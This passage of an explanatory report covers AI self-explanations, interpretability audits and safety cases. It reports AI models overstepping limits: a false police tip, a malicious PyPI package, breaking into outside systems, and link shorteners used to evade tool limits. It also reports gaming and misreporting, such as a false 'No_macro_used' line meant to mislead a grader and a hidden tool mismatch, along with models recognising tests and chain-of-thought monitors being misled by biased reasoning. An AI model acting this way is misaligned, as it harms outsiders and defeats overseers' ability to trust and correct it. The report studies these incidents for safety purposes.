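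Explanations also tend to add less when the predictor sees the model's full response, which often contains clues to how the model approached the task. Mayne and colleagues found that stronger predictors benefited less too. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79.4% to 84.2%. These are normalised gains of 34% and 23%. Self-explanations are therefore likely to be most useful for simple decisions with few possible causes, when the reader has little other information.

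### Predictions far from the tested cases

Even a perfect score in these tests would not establish the absence claim. Suppose a bank's model normally judges loans by income and debt but approves any application that contains a certain rare phrase. Its explanations of ordinary decisions could be completely accurate and predict its answers to every similar application without the phrase, for a gain of 100%, yet reveal nothing about the hidden rule.

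The tests mainly use nearby cases because an explanation should be most informative there. When Mayne and colleagues compared records that could differ in up to one, three or five facts, the gain for Qwen3-32B fell as more facts were allowed to differ. An attacker can choose an input that differs from every tested case in far more than five ways.

Average accuracy, like average error, can also hide rare failures. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee. CHIVE can also miss rare failures, because it investigates only behaviour that appears in at least 30% of responses to a prompt.

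The models in these tests also had no obvious reason to mislead. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would stay accurate if a model were trying to hide something.

### Running the edited input

Running the edited input, when possible, is usually better than predicting the result from an explanation. Even with explanations, the predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study were wrong about one time in five. Running the input gives the model's answer directly, and running it several times shows how much the answer varies. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about their own test, which matters only as a stand-in for questions that nobody can settle by running the model.

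Comparing runs also supports a causal claim without relying on what Gemma or an NLA writes about the cause. The drop from 26 errors to 1 is strong evidence that the parameter names affected Gemma's answer. It doesn't show how the names had that effect inside the network, but someone fixing the program's documentation may not need to know.

Edits have their own problems. Roughly a tenth of the edits that Karvonen and colleagues checked did not give the same result when repeated from a description, and roughly a tenth changed more than one thing at once. There can also be too many edits to try, since a prompt with 20 sentences has about a million possible combinations of sentences to remove. An explanation can save a lot of work by suggesting which edits to try first.

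Researchers cannot always edit a scenario to change only the factor they want to study. For example, to test whether a model behaved well only because it had identified the scenario as a likely test, they could make the scenario more realistic, but this would change many other things that might also affect its behaviour. Developers already use tools that read activations to investigate such questions. These tools have failed on simpler cases, where people could check the answers, and Karvonen and colleagues consider this a bad sign for the harder ones.

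## Explanations in audits of released models and in safety cases

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate odd behaviour that ordinary testing had found but not explained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several of these cases, which are among the best evidence that explanations can help with a real model.

### Russian replies and a rigged calculator

In one of these cases, the model replied in Russian to English messages, which the team traced to training examples with translated prompts and untranslated replies. The model still answered in Russian when the team changed the word "vodka" in one message to "champagne", which suggests that "vodka" was not the trigger. The team also examined five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages. The NLA's descriptions kept mentioning the right language, while mentions of other foreign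 languages stayed near zero.

Finding those examples makes the team's explanation likely, although retraining the model without them would be a more direct test. The NLA suggested where to look, and in Karvonen and colleagues' test, older Claude models could often do that too.

The rigged calculator raised a question about the model's intent. An automated behavioural test, not an NLA, first showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored tool results. In this case it gave the right answer, 491, without mentioning that the calculator had returned a different result. Its instructions described tool results as hidden from the user, but also required it to report them accurately.

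The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model wrote its answer. The team concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported part of this account. It showed that a component for numbers ending in 91, which had been active since the model read the question, outweighed one for the calculator's result. But the graph showed only where the answer came from, so the conclusion about intent depends on the NLA's descriptions not mentioning deception at earlier positions. That is weak evidence, because NLAs often leave things out.

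The team found a more worrying case in a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. The model was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts for generating code, in a programming task. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The model wrote nothing about how its work would be graded, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the line as a trick to mislead it.

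Anyone could have caught the false statement by reading the script. The NLA's description also attributed a motive to the model, which matters because a model that misleads graders may do so in other tasks. But nobody has a record of the model's true motive to check this against.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit is informative only if the model behaves during it as it would in ordinary use. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

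In one test, Anthropic checks whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But the NLA's descriptions included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA at 50 random positions in each of the model's responses. Another model checked the descriptions for references to a test. If it found one in any of the 50 descriptions, the researchers counted the whole conversation as showing awareness.

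They did this for 16 evaluations, seven of the model's alignment and nine of its abilities. By this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of conversations on 10 of the 16. On seven of those 10, it never wrote about being tested. It did so in more than 5% of conversations only on the blackmail test.

The 5% line comes from a comparison with 50 coding sessions from inside Anthropic, which were not tests. The method flagged two of them, or 4%, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, the true rate of such flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a score slightly above 5% may mean little. Counting a conversation after a single flagged description also magnifies small errors. If the checker wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, then

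1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of conversations would appear to show awareness when there was none.

The researchers warn that the measure isn't calibrated. A score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, so they recommend using scores only to compare evaluations or conditions. The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, it showed less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because 50 positions could easily miss a short remark in a response thousands of word fragments long. Even right next to such remarks, the descriptions did not mention a test.

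So these figures are good evidence that a model can represent a situation as a test more often than its words alone indicate. They don't show how often recognising a test changes what the model does, because a model could recognise one and still act as it would anywhere else.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Later in 2026, Anthropic disclosed behaviour that was a problem whatever the model's motive. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the cases into four kinds:

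- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact of the cases it had identified to be minimal.

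Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a site where the public can share information about unsolved murders in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a false tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model presented itself as someone who might know about the case, and that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

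The model need not have had a hidden objective to write the false tip. Filling in a form is an obvious example task for a page that has one, and the model may not have considered that real detectives would read the result. An audit that looked only for hidden objectives could miss this kind of fault.

Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a secret. The models' instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

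In an assessment published in September, Anthropic described how it found these incidents. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which Anthropic found only in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as severe.

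These searches used records of what the models had written and done, not readings of their activations. Anthropic applied NLAs afterwards to try to explain incidents it already knew about.

### When a model's stated reason misled its developer

In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. During the incident, the model's chain of thought repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

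In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic changed its view after running counterfactual tests. If Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought the internet was simulated, then signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. Researchers reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package, and made its tool outputs look more clearly real. The share of runs in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of runs with or without this change.

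The stated belief had some effect. When the output included one explicit statement that the model was connected to a live computer on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. It seems to have needed far more evidence to stop than to continue.

When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated the evidence as real for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it carry on.

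NLAs supported the same conclusion but added little evidence. The model's reasoning referred to its surroundings as simulated at 234 steps, and at 44 of these (19%) the NLA's descriptions suggested that the surroundings were real. When the team asked the model whether it was doing harm, it gave 2,430 reassuring answers, and in 103 of these (4%) the descriptions consistently suggested that it was rationalising. Anthropic notes that "building a justification for continuing" might only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation. It regards the evidence from these tools as inconclusive on its own.

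Claude Opus 4.7 gave a more reliable account of its reasons. It attacked a real company whose name almost matched that of its fictional target. Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. To test this, researchers changed what the model saw just before the attack and measured how often it still interacted with the company's systems:

| Change | Share of runs with any interaction |
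|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A direct note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, while evidence that the model lacked permission made a large one. We would expect this if the model's account was roughly right. Both models gave plausible reasons, and reading their reasoning was not enough to tell which account to trust.

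Yet Anthropic says it still trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than interpretability tools or edited transcripts, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That experience seems a better reason to start with a model's words than to rely on them. The wording of a question can also change the answer. When researchers told Mythos 5 that its reply would be a private note, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

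Biased reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. Monitors designed to block actions in real time caught these behaviours reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

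### What case reports leave out

Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added such a test. In the simulated version, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

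Outsiders also found problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In nine of the institute's 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In this case, the institute had deliberately enabled internet access.

Reports like these can show that a method helped at least once, but not how often it helps. Developers choose which cases to publish, and the people who described the Opus 4.6 successes had also developed NLAs. If NLAs had helped with only three of 100 puzzling behaviours, the company could have published the same three stories. To measure a success rate, it would have to choose the cases before knowing the results and report all of them.

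Missed faults are an even bigger gap, because nobody has a record of them. We know about the fourth break-in only because Anthropic happened to gather more transcripts. Independent investigators can reduce this problem. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, but METR can't count faults that nobody has noticed either.

### A small safety case

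Such evidence provides assurance only when someone connects it to a particular claim. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence establishes relevant facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

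Suppose a hospital wants a language-model agent to read patients' notes and adjust the pumps that give them painkillers. One claim in its safety case might be:

On this hospital's wards, no pump controlled by the agent delivers more than 10 ml in any hour.

The rest of the case could look like this:

| Argument | Evidence | Main doubt | Where an explanation could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate limiter blocks larger doses | A proof about the limiter's code, and tests of the pump | The agent might reach the pump by another route | Not needed, since the limiter works whatever the agent's reasons |
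| The agent rarely requests too much | 3,000 realistic tests without an excessive request | The agent might behave differently outside tests | Signs that the agent recognised the tests |
| The agent doesn't try to get round the limiter | Audits and records of its actions | The audits might miss such attempts | Leads for auditors, who then test them |
| Nurses can stop a pump in time | Drills and alarm records | Nurses might trust the agent too much | Reasons that a nurse can quickly check against the notes |

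Safety depends mostly on the limiter, because the 3,000 tests can't rule out that the agent asks for too much in just under one in 1,000 decisions. At that rate, if the agent made 200 decisions a day, the hospital would get an excessive request about every five days.

A limiter is useful only if the agent can't avoid it. Claude has used link shorteners to get around its page-fetching tool, so this is a realistic concern. Engineers should look for other routes to the pump directly, by checking which computers the agent can reach and which passwords it can find. If an explanation reveals that the agent was looking for another route, the hospital should stop using the agent. But an explanation that didn't mention one would add little to the safety case.

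The claim is also narrow. A pump that never gave painkillers would satisfy it, and so would an agent that gave every patient 9 ml an hour, which could be dangerous for some. The hospital would need further claims about whether each dose suits the patient, and those are much harder to specify.

Without the limiter, the same claim would be easier to support for a conventional controller that calculates doses with a fixed formula:

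| | Conventional controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Covers the dose limit and each function of the program | Covers the dose limit but not most of what the agent can do |
| Review | Engineers can link each line of code to a requirement | Engineers can review the tools and instructions but can't read the weights |
| Testing | Supports a limit on the failure rate in similar use | Does the same only if the agent behaves similarly in tests and in use |
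| Proof | Feasible for the dose calculation | Beyond current methods for the agent itself |
| Updates | Engineers can review the change and repeat the affected tests | A supplier might change the model without notice, so old tests may not count |
| Role of explanations | Small, since the code shows how the program calculates a dose | Useful for finding faults, but weak evidence that there are none |

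Lee and colleagues give several reasons for this gap. Traditional safety cases assume that engineers designed a system to precise requirements and that it stays the same after approval. But AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and they often have no agreed set of right answers to test against. They might therefore argue only that a system is no worse than the one it replaces, which may not have been formally approved either.

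AI developers have already written documents that resemble safety cases. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. The report did not cover harm caused mainly by people, or faults such as flattery and writing code just to pass particular tests. This narrower claim is easier to defend than the absence claim, but readers have to remember what it leaves out.

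### Can behavioural evidence support the claims regulators want?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments increasingly expect evidence of things that testing cannot establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during every test gets the same results as a model without one.

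This is correct for a model that conceals its objective perfectly, but real models often don't. In AuditBench, an agent with the best text-only tools found more than half of the planted behaviours, even in models trained not to admit them. So behavioural tests can provide evidence against a hidden objective, even if they can't rule it out. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or whether a model has a particular ability.

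One proposal is to give outside evaluators access to models' internals so that they can intervene on activations, compare models before and after training, and use linear probes. The proposal cites an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. This is impressive, but the researchers already knew which responses were deceptive. A probe might fail on a kind of deception its designers hadn't thought of.

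Seth and Sankarapu's other main example is weaker. They write that teams with interpretability tools did better in the Marks auditing game than the team denied data access. But that comparison can't separate the value of the tools from that of the data, which described the planted objective. They also say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own, so for now nobody has a method that can verify these absence claims.

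### Safety as a result of design

Feakins and colleagues think that AI developers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method behind it. Many proposed cases for advanced AI start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers argue that an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of that argument. They also keep updating the case while the engine is in service.

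Feakins and colleagues recommend that developers start by listing what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how severe each hazard is, and deciding how to reduce it before and during training. For example, to reduce the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, developers might change its training data, test whether the change worked, and keep checking after release. Without this process, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used merely to approve decisions people have already made.

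Explanations are more useful in this approach than in a final inspection. With the Russian replies, for example, an explanation suggested a fault in the training data while developers could still correct it, and they could check the data without trusting the NLA.

However, engineers usually know more about how a design decision will affect an engine than AI developers know about how training will affect a model. Anthropic examined its training data to find out why Mythos 5's reasoning was so biased, but could not identify a single cause. Adding more training environments designed to improve alignment did reduce biased reasoning in a separate test. So developers can sometimes find a change that helps before they understand the fault, but a safety case based on such changes depends heavily on testing.

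The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that safety cases encourage bad reasoning, and thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. The disagreement is partly about whether companies would write good safety cases. A developer that has already decided to release a model has a reason to emphasise the evidence in its favour, so the list of doubts matters as much as the list of evidence.

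### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires some kinds of explanation but doesn't set a test for whether they are faithful. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

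Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, "correctly interpret" its output, and override or stop it. Seth and Sankarapu object that the Act doesn't define how faithful an interpretation must be or how anyone should check it. They argue that a saliency map would be enough on a permissive reading. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps hardly change when all the network's weights are replaced with random values.

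Other articles of the Act require developers to manage risks and to achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. But a developer could meet those requirements and still give overseers an explanation that misrepresents how the system works.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital's pneumonia model or pump controller would probably fall under the later date.

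Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly to aircraft, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency regulates. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) treats explanations as one part of a larger body of evidence. The agency also expects developers to control the quality of their data, define the system's operating conditions, and show that the trained model performs well enough under them.

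The guidance distinguishes between explanations for different people. Engineers and accident investigators need to study how a system behaved, and may have months to do it. A pilot needs an explanation that is clear and relevant at the moment of decision. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.
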